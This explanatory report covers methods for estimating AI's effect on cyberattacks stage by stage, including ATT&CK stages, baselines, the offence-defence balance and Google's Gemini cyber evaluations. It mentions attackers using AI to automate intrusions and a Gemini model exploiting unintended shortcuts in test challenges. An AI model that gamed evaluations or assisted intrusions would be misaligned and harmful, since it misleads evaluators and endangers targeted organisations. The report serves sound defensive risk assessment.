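# Estimating AI's effect on cyberattacks stage by stage

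## Intrusion stages, uplift and the single-balance question

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems, usually to steal data, extort money, spy or cause disruption. Intruders usually work through a series of stages, each with its own aim, and an AI model that writes good email may help a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. AI's usefulness to defenders, who use it to find software flaws and sort through security alerts, may also vary by task. Estimating AI's effect on cyberattacks therefore requires first defining the stages and what counts as help.

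### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder targets an invented firm that makes pumps and employs 300 people. From the firm's website, job adverts and employees' public profiles, the intruder learns which remote-access product it uses and who pays the invoices. The intruder then sends a convincing message to a clerk in accounts, obtains a working password and logs in as the clerk. Before doing anything else, the intruder sets up a second means of access in case the clerk changes the password. The clerk's account has limited permissions, but a badly configured server lets the intruder gain administrator rights. With those, the intruder moves from the clerk's computer to the file server, and from there to the machine that holds the backups. Two weeks after the first message, the intruder copies the customer contracts, encrypts the ordering system and demands payment.

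The usual names for these steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims during an intrusion, and techniques, which are specific ways of achieving those aims. Reading up on the firm was reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan with. Logging in as the clerk was initial access, the first foothold in the target's systems. The second way in was persistence, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes as keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Taking on the administrator's rights was privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than the first foothold gave. Going from the clerk's computer to the file server and the backups was lateral movement. The encryption was impact, the harm at the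 end. MITRE lists data theft separately, as exfiltration, but the stolen contracts are part of the damage to the pump firm, and it is simpler to count theft as impact unless a source keeps the two apart.

Real intrusions are less orderly than this one. CISA notes that privilege escalation often overlaps with persistence, because a feature that keeps an intruder in the system can also run with higher rights. Stages also recur. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives the example of an attacker who prepares tools and accounts to get in and then has to prepare more to escalate or spread.

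### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between an attacker's or defender's results with AI and the same actor's results without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly defines it as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, and notes that the term's meaning varies. Safety researchers mostly use it for help that could create or amplify a risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable gain. The wider sense suits cyberattacks better because defenders get uplift too.

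The harder part is choosing the baseline, which is the estimate of success, cost or time without significant help from AI. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as comparing people who have an AI model against a relevant baseline, such as people who have only the internet. That description concerns biological and chemical weapons, but it also applies to cyberattacks. An intruder without AI still has search engines, hacking forums and free attack tools, and Lohn observes that even the earliest cyberattacks could run automatically and at scale. An analyst who leaves all that out of the baseline will credit AI with work that older tools could already do.

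Baselines are also getting harder to observe. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in their operations, so analysts increasingly have to imagine what the same actor would do without it. Comparing attack counts from before and after AI arrived does not solve this, because a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection.

AI can change four things, and an estimate should say which of them it is about.

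The first is the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, measures this as efficacy uplift, the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the expected probability at baseline. Reports of this ratio should include the baseline, because increases from 2% to 4% and from 40% to 80% both give an uplift of 2, but over a hundred attempts the smaller increase adds two successes and the larger adds forty.

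AI may also reduce the hours of skilled work an attack takes without changing the attack or its odds of success. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report from November 2025 of an attacker who had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. That figure measures how much of the labour was automated, and doesn't show whether the intrusion was more likely to succeed.

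Speed is a separate question, because much of an intrusion is spent waiting. An intruder may need five minutes to write the message to the clerk and then wait three days for the clerk to open it, and AI can shorten only the five minutes. Lohn argues more generally that a whole campaign stays slow if any part of it does.

Finally, AI can increase the number of attempts, either by enabling new attackers or by letting existing ones try more targets. If attempts double, defenders have to halve the success rate per attempt to keep the number of intrusions the same. Lohn also describes a partial offset, which is that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover attackers' methods and trace their infrastructure.

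*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses only two categories. Capability uplift lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift raises the scale and speed of attacks. The Google DeepMind researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. That model is long out of date, but the distinction is still useful because a firm that faces better attackers needs better defences, whereas a firm that faces the same attacks more often mostly needs a cheaper and quicker way to deal with them. Four categories are worth the extra trouble because the effects feed into each other. An attacker may spend saved labour on more attempts, and an analyst who treats the saved labour and the extra attempts as separate gains counts the same help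 twice.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Most people want an answer to the single-balance question, which comes from international relations. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the offence-defence balance as a way of judging how likely states are to fight. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. In cyberspace, many people believe the attacker has the advantage, though Lohn finds no consensus on that.

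Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the October update to the *International AI Safety Report*, treat AI's effect on the balance as an open question and give an argument for each side. An attacker can do damage after finding just one critical flaw, while defenders must find and patch every flaw to guarantee security. But an attacker commonly has to take several actions to complete an attack, and each gives defenders a chance to detect it. Both arguments apply to the pump firm. One clerk's mistake was enough to let the intruder in. The intruder then set up new access, took on an administrator's rights and connected to the backup machine from a computer that had never connected to it before, and any of these actions could have set off an alarm.

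The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Lohn points out that the attacker needs "only one success" across whole campaigns, not across the steps within one. Each campaign has to get past the full set of defences, but the attacker can keep running campaigns until one works. The attacker therefore benefits from being able to try many times, while the defender benefits from the many steps each try requires. There are exceptions in both directions. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read other people's private information directly from public-facing servers, with few further defences to overcome. A spy who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed again each time defenders find and remove them.

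AI's effect on the one-flaw argument depends mainly on how far the weaknesses found by attackers' and defenders' systems overlap, which nobody has measured well. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI system that identifies and fixes a million likely weaknesses and techniques, and a weaker offensive one that identifies only a thousand. If both draw more or less at random from a large pool, one of the thousand may well lie outside the million, and the attacker gets in. If the stronger system instead finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing left to use and needs an AI system at least as good as the defender's. The number of flaws a campaign needs also matters, because an attacker who needs several risks revealing the good ones in failed attempts.

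One weakness of the many-steps argument is that an opportunity for detection is worth little if nobody is looking. Defenders can record almost anything that happens on their own networks, but the records are too large for people to read, and smaller organisations cannot pay for staff around the clock. AI that could investigate alerts reliably would help them greatly. But attackers can study a network too. Lohn cites Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's offensive cyber team, as saying that his team took the time to know a target network better than the people who designed it and the people securing it. If AI speeds intruders through a network more than it speeds up the people trying to catch them, the defender's advantage from these steps shrinks.

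### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms like the pump maker each face one serious attempt a year. Without AI, attackers get a foothold in 200 firms, and half of those firms catch them before they spread, so 100 firms suffer harm. AI-written messages then double the footholds to 400, but AI monitoring raises the share caught to 80%, so only 80 firms suffer harm. AI has slightly favoured the defenders if we measure harm, even though it has doubled the attackers' success at breaking in.

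If another 1,000 firms were identical except that they had no AI monitoring and still caught only half, their cases of harm would rise from 100 to 200. Across all 2,000 firms the total would rise from 200 to 280, so the overall verdict would be that AI favours attackers, even though half the firms were better off than before. That verdict would be wrong for those firms, and the others could not learn from it that they needed better defences inside the network rather than against email attacks.

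There is good reason to expect AI's effects to be this uneven. Lohn points to where the work happens. Defenders can run as much computing power on their own networks as they can afford. An intruder inside someone else's network has to use the victim's machines or send data out to a remote model, and either may reveal the intrusion. Looking for flaws in publicly available code carries no such risk, because attackers can do it on their own machines. Planting a hidden foothold is also quite different from finding and removing one, so an AI model might be good at one task but not the other. Lohn considered how AI might change nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's and another 48 propositions about cyber conflict, and concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer".

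The meaning of "balance" also varies by author. It can refer to the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage, the power to coerce, or inconvenience such as having to remember thirty passwords. Even the money is hard to estimate. Lohn mentions published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

Attackers differ at least as much as firms do. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND introduced a scale of operational capacity that runs from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) restates OC1 as roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000; OC2 as a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000; OC3 as ten experienced professionals with several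 months and $1 million, or an insider; OC4 as a hundred people with a year and $10 million; and OC5 as a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion. A model that writes fluent messages in a foreign language helps somebody at OC1 a good deal, but probably helps a team at OC5 very little, because that team will have hired people who speak the language.

### The case for a single verdict

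Still, people have a reason to ask for one answer. A government deciding whether a company may release a new model cannot easily allow it for patching and forbid it for breaking in, because much of the underlying work is the same. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that broad restrictions may slow the spread of defensive tools, while loose ones may help attackers. Giving vetted organisations access first is a partial solution, but somebody still has to weigh the gains against the losses and reach a single verdict, even if it is never written down. A company board faces a similar decision when it sets the total security budget for next year.

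Lohn would reply that the verdict matters less than it seems, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence whoever is ahead now. This argument seems right for choosing between defensive measures. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly complain that a high score on one isolated hacking skill in an AI test does not help a defender decide what to buy, and estimates by stage are more useful for that. Lohn's argument is less convincing for a yes-or-no decision about release, which depends on the size of the net effect.

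A more awkward objection is that an analyst can define the stages to suit a conclusion. Suppose AI helps attackers with everything up to the moment of entry and nothing afterwards. That covers four of the seven stages in the "kill chain" of the defence company Lockheed Martin, but three of the fifteen tactics on MITRE's current list. The same facts could therefore support a headline that AI helps with most of an attack or with about a fifth of it. The lists also change. CISA's page has fourteen tactics, including Defense Evasion. MITRE now lists Stealth under that tactic's old number and has added a new tactic, Defense Impairment. A count of the stages at which AI helps would have changed even if attackers did nothing differently.

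This objection is strong against counting stages but weaker against estimating AI's effect on each one. An analyst can fix the list of stages before looking at the evidence on AI, estimate the effect on each stage separately, and combine the estimates according to how much each stage matters to the outcome. The analyst can then split one stage in two and recalculate. If the combined estimate changes much, it came from the list of stages rather than the evidence.

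## Choosing the stages, the attacker and the baseline

An analyst can usually start from one of several existing models of attack stages. These were designed for various purposes, but none was meant to measure AI's effect, and each fits some intrusions badly.

### Four models of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) sets out Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (packing malicious code into a file), delivery, exploitation (getting the code to run), installation of a backdoor (a hidden way back in), command and control (a channel for giving the compromised machine orders) and actions on objectives. The company was defending itself against patient spies who emailed malicious documents to a few staff. Such a spy has to complete every phase, so blocking any one stops the attack. In March 2009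 the company stopped three attempts by the same group. The third used a PowerPoint flaw that the vendor did not know about, but the attackers had reused their backdoor and its installer, and defenders who had studied the first two attempts recognised the pattern.

The last phase on this list, actions on objectives, is too broad for estimating AI's effect. It covers moving between machines, stealing data and wrecking systems, so it includes nearly everything that determines the damage. The other six phases cover getting in and taking control.

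MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 with the opposite emphasis, on what intruders do once they are inside a network. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needed a common vocabulary for this behaviour for a research project on detecting intruders in Windows networks. The catalogue now also covers other operating systems and cloud services, and draws mainly on public incident reports. The current version, v20 of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year, so estimates should include the version used.

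Pols designed the Unified Kill Chain, a model for analysing and comparing attacks, in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model, which Microsoft dates to 2017, combines elements of the kill chain and ATT&CK into 18 stages.

An attack tree breaks an attack down by goal rather than by stage. Schneier (1999) proposed it in *Attack Trees* as a way to model threats against computer systems. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps the attacker has to combine. A tree is good for comparing routes, but it does not show the order of events unless the analyst adds it, and each new goal requires a new tree.

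The intrusion at the pump firm looks like this in each of the four:

| What the intruder did | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain | Attack tree (goal: the firm pays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read up on the firm | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Preparation for "trick an employee" |
| Tricked the clerk and logged in | Delivery, exploitation | Initial access | Social engineering | "Get in", by one of several routes |
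| Set up a second way in | Installation | Persistence | Persistence | "Keep access for two weeks" |
| Took administrator rights | Actions on objectives | Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | "Gain control of the servers" |
| Moved to the file server and backups | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | Lateral movement | "Reach the files and backups" |
| Copied the contracts | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration | Collection, exfiltration | "Gain leverage", first option |
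| Encrypted the ordering system | Actions on objectives | Impact | Impact | "Gain leverage", second option |

Weaponisation does not appear in the table because the intruder used a real password and had no malicious file to prepare. The tree, unlike the lists, shows that theft and encryption are alternatives, either of which might be enough to make the firm pay.

A small attack tree with branches labelled using ATT&CK's names is probably the best choice for most estimates. Drawing the tree makes the analyst decide which steps the attacker needs, and the names make evidence easier to find. The kill chain still works well for the kind of attack it was designed for, and for explaining the result to a board.

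### From a catalogue to a list of required stages

MITRE's table of tactics starts with reconnaissance and ends with impact, but MITRE describes the tactics as unordered and notes that a single intrusion may not include all of them. An analyst therefore can't simply assign each tactic a probability and multiply along the row. Some tactics also recur. The intruder at the pump firm had to look around, which MITRE calls discovery, on the clerk's computer, again on the file server and again near the backups. If each look has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed about 73% of the time, so the analyst has to say whether the figure for discovery covers one look or all of them.

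Other attacks skip tactics. A fraudster who gets into the clerk's mailbox and changes the bank details on an invoice may never need administrator rights or a second machine. Multiplying in the odds of those steps would make the fraud look much harder than it is.

The number of techniques under each tactic doesn't show how important that tactic is either. Before this year's reorganisation, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group affiliated with MITRE, listed 44 techniques for defense evasion and nine for lateral movement. The gap exists because people have described more ways of hiding than of spreading, not because hiding is five times as important.

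A better way to choose stages is to ask whether failure at each one would end the attack. If it would, the stage belongs in the chain. If the intruder would try another way, the candidate is one option within a larger stage. If the attack would continue with worse odds or a smaller payoff, the analyst should count that effect in the later estimate it changes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use similar rules in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the method behind SaferAI's cyber models. They work backwards from the harm to the events required for it, leave out "nice to haves" and avoid steps that would count the same failure twice.

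Reconnaissance fails this test at the pump firm, because an intruder who had learned nothing could still have sent a generic message to all 300 employees. Its effect should be counted in the odds of getting in. Persistence is harder to judge, because the intruder needed the second way in only if the clerk changed the password, say on day three. Defining the stage by its result, "still has access on day fourteen", avoids this problem. Reaching the backups is necessary if the intruder is demanding payment to restore the ordering system, since a firm with good backups can restore it without paying, but it is unnecessary if the intruder only wants the contracts.

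So the analyst can apply the test only after deciding what the attacker wants and what counts as one attack. Blocking the first email in the campaign against Lockheed Martin ended that attempt, but the attackers tried again the next day. It is usually cleaner to estimate a single attempt and count the attempts separately.

The test is also limited to AI's effect on whether the attack succeeds. AI might save days of reconnaissance without changing that outcome, so an analyst estimating labour or speed should keep the dropped stages on a second list.

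### How splitting and merging change the answer

These invented figures describe attempts on a firm whose remote login requires a second check after the password. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a working password | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Pass the second login check | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Gain administrator rights | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
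| Reach the backups | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |

The stage that AI seems to help most depends on how the analyst divides the attack. With four steps, AI seems to help most with gaining administrator rights. Another analyst might merge the first two steps into "initial access" and the last two into "movement inside the network". The chance of success at initial access then rises from 20% to 45%, a ratio of 2.25, while the chance for movement inside rises from 20% to 36%, a ratio of 1.8, so AI seems to help more with getting in. Measuring the increases in percentage points gives the same reversal. The attackers, the firm and the AI are the same in both versions, and so is the overall chance of success, which rises from 4% to 16.2%.

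This happens because the ratios multiply. Merging two stages that AI helps gives a larger ratio than either had, and splitting a stage gives smaller ones. If initial access is split into three equal parts, each has a ratio of only about 1.3. Using a logarithmic scale helps somewhat because the parts then add up, so getting in accounts for 58% of the total rise whether the analyst treats it as one stage or two. The ranking of individual stages still depends on how the attack is divided, so any claim about the stage where AI helps most should come with the list of stages used.

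MITRE's decision to split defense evasion into two tactics in April had the same effect (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An AI tool that helped intruders both hide and disable alarms went from helping with one of 14 tactics (7%) to two of 15 (13%).

Splitting an attack into smaller steps involves a trade-off. Murray and colleagues point out that experts find small, self-contained steps easier to estimate, and that such steps are easier to match to a particular test of an AI model. But a detailed breakdown will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess. Experts may also picture different mechanisms at different steps, so the combined figure may not describe an attack anyone could carry out. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a stage when good data exist for its overall result. If the pump firm's insurer knows how often attackers get into similar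 firms, replacing that figure with four guesses is unlikely to improve the estimate.

### Fixing the attacker, the target and the method

Schneier argued that the word "security" has little meaning without the question "Secure from whom?" Uplift also has little meaning unless we specify the attacker. For example, the cost estimates in O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on attack trees, assume an attacker who hires people for each task. They could look very different for a skilled intruder who does the work alone.

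An estimate that doesn't specify the attacker can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong. Suppose 20 professionals attack firms like the pump maker and 12 succeed, a success rate of 60%. AI then raises the professionals' rate to 70% and lets 80 amateurs join in, of whom 20% succeed. There are now 30 successes in 100 attempts. The professionals have improved and the number of successful attacks has more than doubled, but the average success rate has halved, so an analyst looking only at the average would conclude that AI had hurt the attackers.

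AI's effect also depends on the target and the method of attack. AI that writes persuasive messages is of little use against a firm whose staff log in with physical security keys, and of no use to an intruder who gets in through an unpatched server.

Murray and colleagues therefore define each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They suggest RAND's OC1 to OC5 scale for actors and the official lists of critical infrastructure sectors for targets. Their examples give 560 combinations, too many to model, so they remove implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those that have been common in the past. SaferAI ended up with nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is biased towards familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That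 seems reasonable for a one-year forecast, but the aim is to estimate what AI changes, and past frequency is a poor guide to attacks that only AI makes practical. Keeping at least one scenario with no precedent would be a simple precaution.

### Setting the baseline

With the scenario fixed, the analyst can estimate each stage for an attacker without AI. Murray and colleagues base their estimates on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, then have a specialist review them. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The expert was therefore paying attention and could spot planted errors, but this is weak evidence that the other nine figures were right.

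Historical records leave out most failed attacks, which can make success rates look too high. Suppose an incident-response company investigates 50 intrusions and finds that the intruder gained administrator rights in 45 of them, or 90%. Firms call in investigators when something has gone badly wrong, so the sample misses intruders who got a foothold but gave up or lost it before anybody noticed. If there were 150 of those, the true success rate was 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

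Defenders can recover some of the missing failures from blocked emails, rejected logins and security tests in which hired specialists attack the firm. Hutchins and colleagues recommend analysing blocked attempts as thoroughly as successful ones, to work out what would have happened next. But a blocked attempt only adds to the count of failures at entry and gives no success rate for the later stages. In all three of the 2009 attempts, actions on objectives is marked "N/A" because the attackers never got that far. Where the number of failures is unknown, the analyst should use a range as the baseline, here 22.5% to 90%, and carry both ends through the calculation.

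Recent data have the opposite problem because they already include attackers who use AI. ATT&CK's October release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps attacks from a year of Anthropic's investigations into the misuse of AI. If attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% with it, and half of them now use it, the recorded average is 20%. AI's uplift is 3 when measured against attackers without AI, but only 1.5 when measured against that average.

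The baseline can come from data collected before capable AI models were widely available, but defences have changed since then. A success rate from 2021, for example, may describe firms that had no second login check. Comparing today's attackers who use AI with those who don't can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in skill. The best approach is probably to start from the older data, adjust openly for changes in defences, and check the result against trials in which similar people attempt the same task with and without AI.

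A company deciding whether to release a new model has a different question. Its baseline should include existing models, because attackers will keep the AI they already have. Both baselines are legitimate, but an estimate made with one cannot be used to answer the question that calls for the other.

### How AI companies build threat models

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how such companies can work out who might misuse a model and how. They take the stages from the kill chain or ATT&CK and state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources. They then choose severe outcomes, partly from historical cases such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, and write scenarios that specify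 the attacker, vulnerabilities, techniques, stages and estimated impact. Next they identify the stages where an attacker would need AI or gain a significant advantage from it, and concentrate their safeguards there. They should revise the whole threat model in response to new incidents and test results.

This is close to the procedure above, except that it starts from the worst outcomes. That makes sense for a company deciding what to prevent, but the resulting scenarios are not a representative sample of attacks, so averaging across them would not give AI's effect on cybercrime in general.

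The companies' published thresholds also do not fully specify the scenario. These thresholds are the levels of capability or risk at which the companies promise further checks or safeguards. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, Amazon's threshold specifies a moderately skilled attacker and a baseline of publicly available research and tools, but no target. One of Meta's thresholds specifies the target, a fully patched corporate network with multi-factor login, but not the attacker. Two companies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, each correct by its own definitions. The Forum adds that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these may be able to do the most harm.

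### What to write down first

Before estimating anything, the analyst should record the following, shown here with entries for the pump firm:

1. The result to estimate and the period: the chance that one attempt leads to a ransom payment, over the next 12 months.
2. The attacker's skill, resources and aim: a capable professional at about OC2 who wants money.
3. The target and its defences, including any AI the defenders use: a 300-person manufacturer with a second login check and no night-time monitoring.
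4. The method, and what the attacker would try if it failed: a deceptive message to staff, then a password bought from another criminal.
5. Where an attempt begins and ends, and whether a second message to the same firm counts as a new one.
6. The required stages, with the result that completes each, and the ATT&CK version that supplied the names.
7. The stages left out, and where their effects went: reconnaissance, counted under getting in and listed separately for labour.
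8. The AI under assessment and the attacker's access to it: a named model, with or without its safeguards.
9. The baseline: which tools and older AI models the attacker already has, which years the data come from, and the adjustments for changes in defences.
10. The assumed number of unrecorded failures at each stage, as a low and a high figure.
11. The evidence that would make the analyst reopen the list, such as a new model release or an attack that fits none of the stages.

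## Finding the stages that cost attackers most

A written scenario usually has more stages than an analyst has time to study. It makes sense to start with the expensive ones, because AI can't save an attacker much on a stage that already costs almost nothing. The main method for finding them is the 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues, which Google has since built into its safety testing of new Gemini models.

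### The cost-collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it sharply reduces the time, money or skill needed for the demanding stages of an attack. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, can take an expert months, so complex attacks have mostly been limited to well-funded groups. If AI does much of that work, poorer groups can afford the same attacks.

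This happens only if AI makes the stage cheaper and the cost of that stage was what kept attackers away. The second condition can fail if, for example, a gang that can now get zero-days for almost no money still has nobody who can work inside a large network, or was already getting in with stolen passwords.

To track these costs, Rodriguez and colleagues borrow the idea of a price index. A statistics office measures inflation by repeatedly pricing a basket of goods, giving more weight to the goods people spend more on. In this case the basket contains typical attacks, and the analyst measures how much AI changes the cost of each.

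The choice of weights can change the answer a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers carry out 90 email frauds at $1,000 each and one zero-day intrusion at $200,000, and that AI halves the cost of the frauds and cuts the cost of the intrusion by 10%. Attacks become 22% cheaper if weighted by spending, but almost 50% cheaper if weighted by number. Price indexes are also less reliable when people change what they buy, and attackers will presumably move towards whatever AI has made cheap. Some of those attacks will be new and missing from the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and they plan to keep updating the basket.

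### The four steps

The framework begins with the choice of basket. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with a public list of major incidents and data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic until it fails
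- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which passes database commands through a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

These types overlap. Phishing is a way to gain access, malware is a tool and a zero-day is a kind of flaw, so a single ransomware attack could involve all three. Rodriguez and colleagues also favoured attacks that seemed likely to benefit from AI, so their basket is not representative of cyberattacks in general.

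The next step is to find the bottlenecks, which this framework defines by cost, mostly the cost of labour. Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list from Mandiant's reconstructions of real attacks, then checked it with ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts studied 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax data breach. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage of the kill chain without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

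| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The 10% rule is generous. If all seven stages cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total, so a stage can cost less than average and still count as a bottleneck. The 13 attacks had 34 bottlenecks, or more than two each on average. The stage where most attacks fail may not be a cost bottleneck. For example, the message to the clerk at the pump firm took very little work, but most messages like it get no reply.

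In the third step, Rodriguez and colleagues ran tests aimed at the bottlenecks, using 50 challenges from a private library owned by the testing company Pattern Labs. Because the challenges were unpublished, the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, for example by breaking into a test system or avoiding detection. It could issue up to 30 commands.

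Finally, the results should feed into a "cost differential score", which would show how much a model could lower the cost of attacks. The framework lists four possible inputs: time taken, success rate, the skill the user still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task against other targets. Of these, Rodriguez and colleagues reported only success rates. They drew a heatmap of possible savings by attack type and stage, but gave no figure for the score.

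### What the first test found

Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, the model Rodriguez and colleagues tested in early 2025, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden and hard to identify), 30% in malware development, about 11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in vulnerability exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did best at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands. The model often got commands slightly wrong, or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed.

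These percentages rest on very few challenges. If each challenge belongs to one skill, the published totals fit only one breakdown, in which the model solved six of 15 challenges in operational security, three of 10 in malware development, one of nine in reconnaissance and one of 16 in exploitation. One more success in exploitation would have put it ahead of reconnaissance. The gap between operational security and exploitation is more reliable. If the model were equally good at both, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the operational security challenges may have been easier.

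Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, usefully drew attention to evasion and persistence, which they said other tests often overlooked even though AI could be particularly effective there. But AI wouldn't necessarily save attackers the most at those stages, because the expert survey found them cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues link operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost.

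This rough illustration assumes that AI cuts a stage's cost by the same percentage as the share of challenges it solves. Cutting the cost of installation and command and control by 40% would make the whole attack about 4% cheaper. Cutting the cost of weaponisation, the closest match for malware development, by 30% would make the attack about 11% cheaper, which is nearly three times the saving even though AI scored lower on that skill.

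### Later Gemini models

Scores rose quickly. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

Some of the rise since Gemini 2.0 may come from changes in the test. In the later tests, the model could search the web. Google also gave it 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200. But an intruder trying to stay hidden in the pump firm's network may be caught on the first mistake, so a model that fails this often would be little help.

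It is hard to say whether the order of the skills has changed, because Google reports Gemini 3 Pro's results by difficulty rather than by skill. The skills have also changed, to reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Still, a model that fails only one hard challenge can't be far behind on many skills, so the 2025 ranking is probably not much use for current models.

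Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble combining the skills. Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned a second set that simulates whole attacks and covers all seven types in the basket. A typical challenge might require reconnaissance, a first break-in, a search of the network and a second break-in. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. A model can therefore do well on nearly every separate skill and still fail to complete a whole attack. However, a score of zero doesn't show which stage stopped the model or how much work it would have saved a human attacker.

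Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed its alert threshold, an early-warning level, but not the "critical capability level" at which a model without safeguards could add substantially to severe harm. Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the model card as quoted by ConductAtlas.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses cyber capabilities against threat models and critical capability levels. It also evaluates how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist attempts to bypass them. An estimate of the effort AI saves attackers should include those evaluations too. If an attacker has to spend a week bypassing a model's safeguards, that week should be subtracted from the time the model saves.

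### Why a solve rate is not a cost saving

Google describes its challenges as a proxy for uplift, reasoning that AI lowers the cost of attacks by automating the skills they need. It also asks experts how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, and has specialists review the test results before it decides whether a model has reached a critical level. These precautions are sensible, but converting solve rates into costs still depends on expert judgement.

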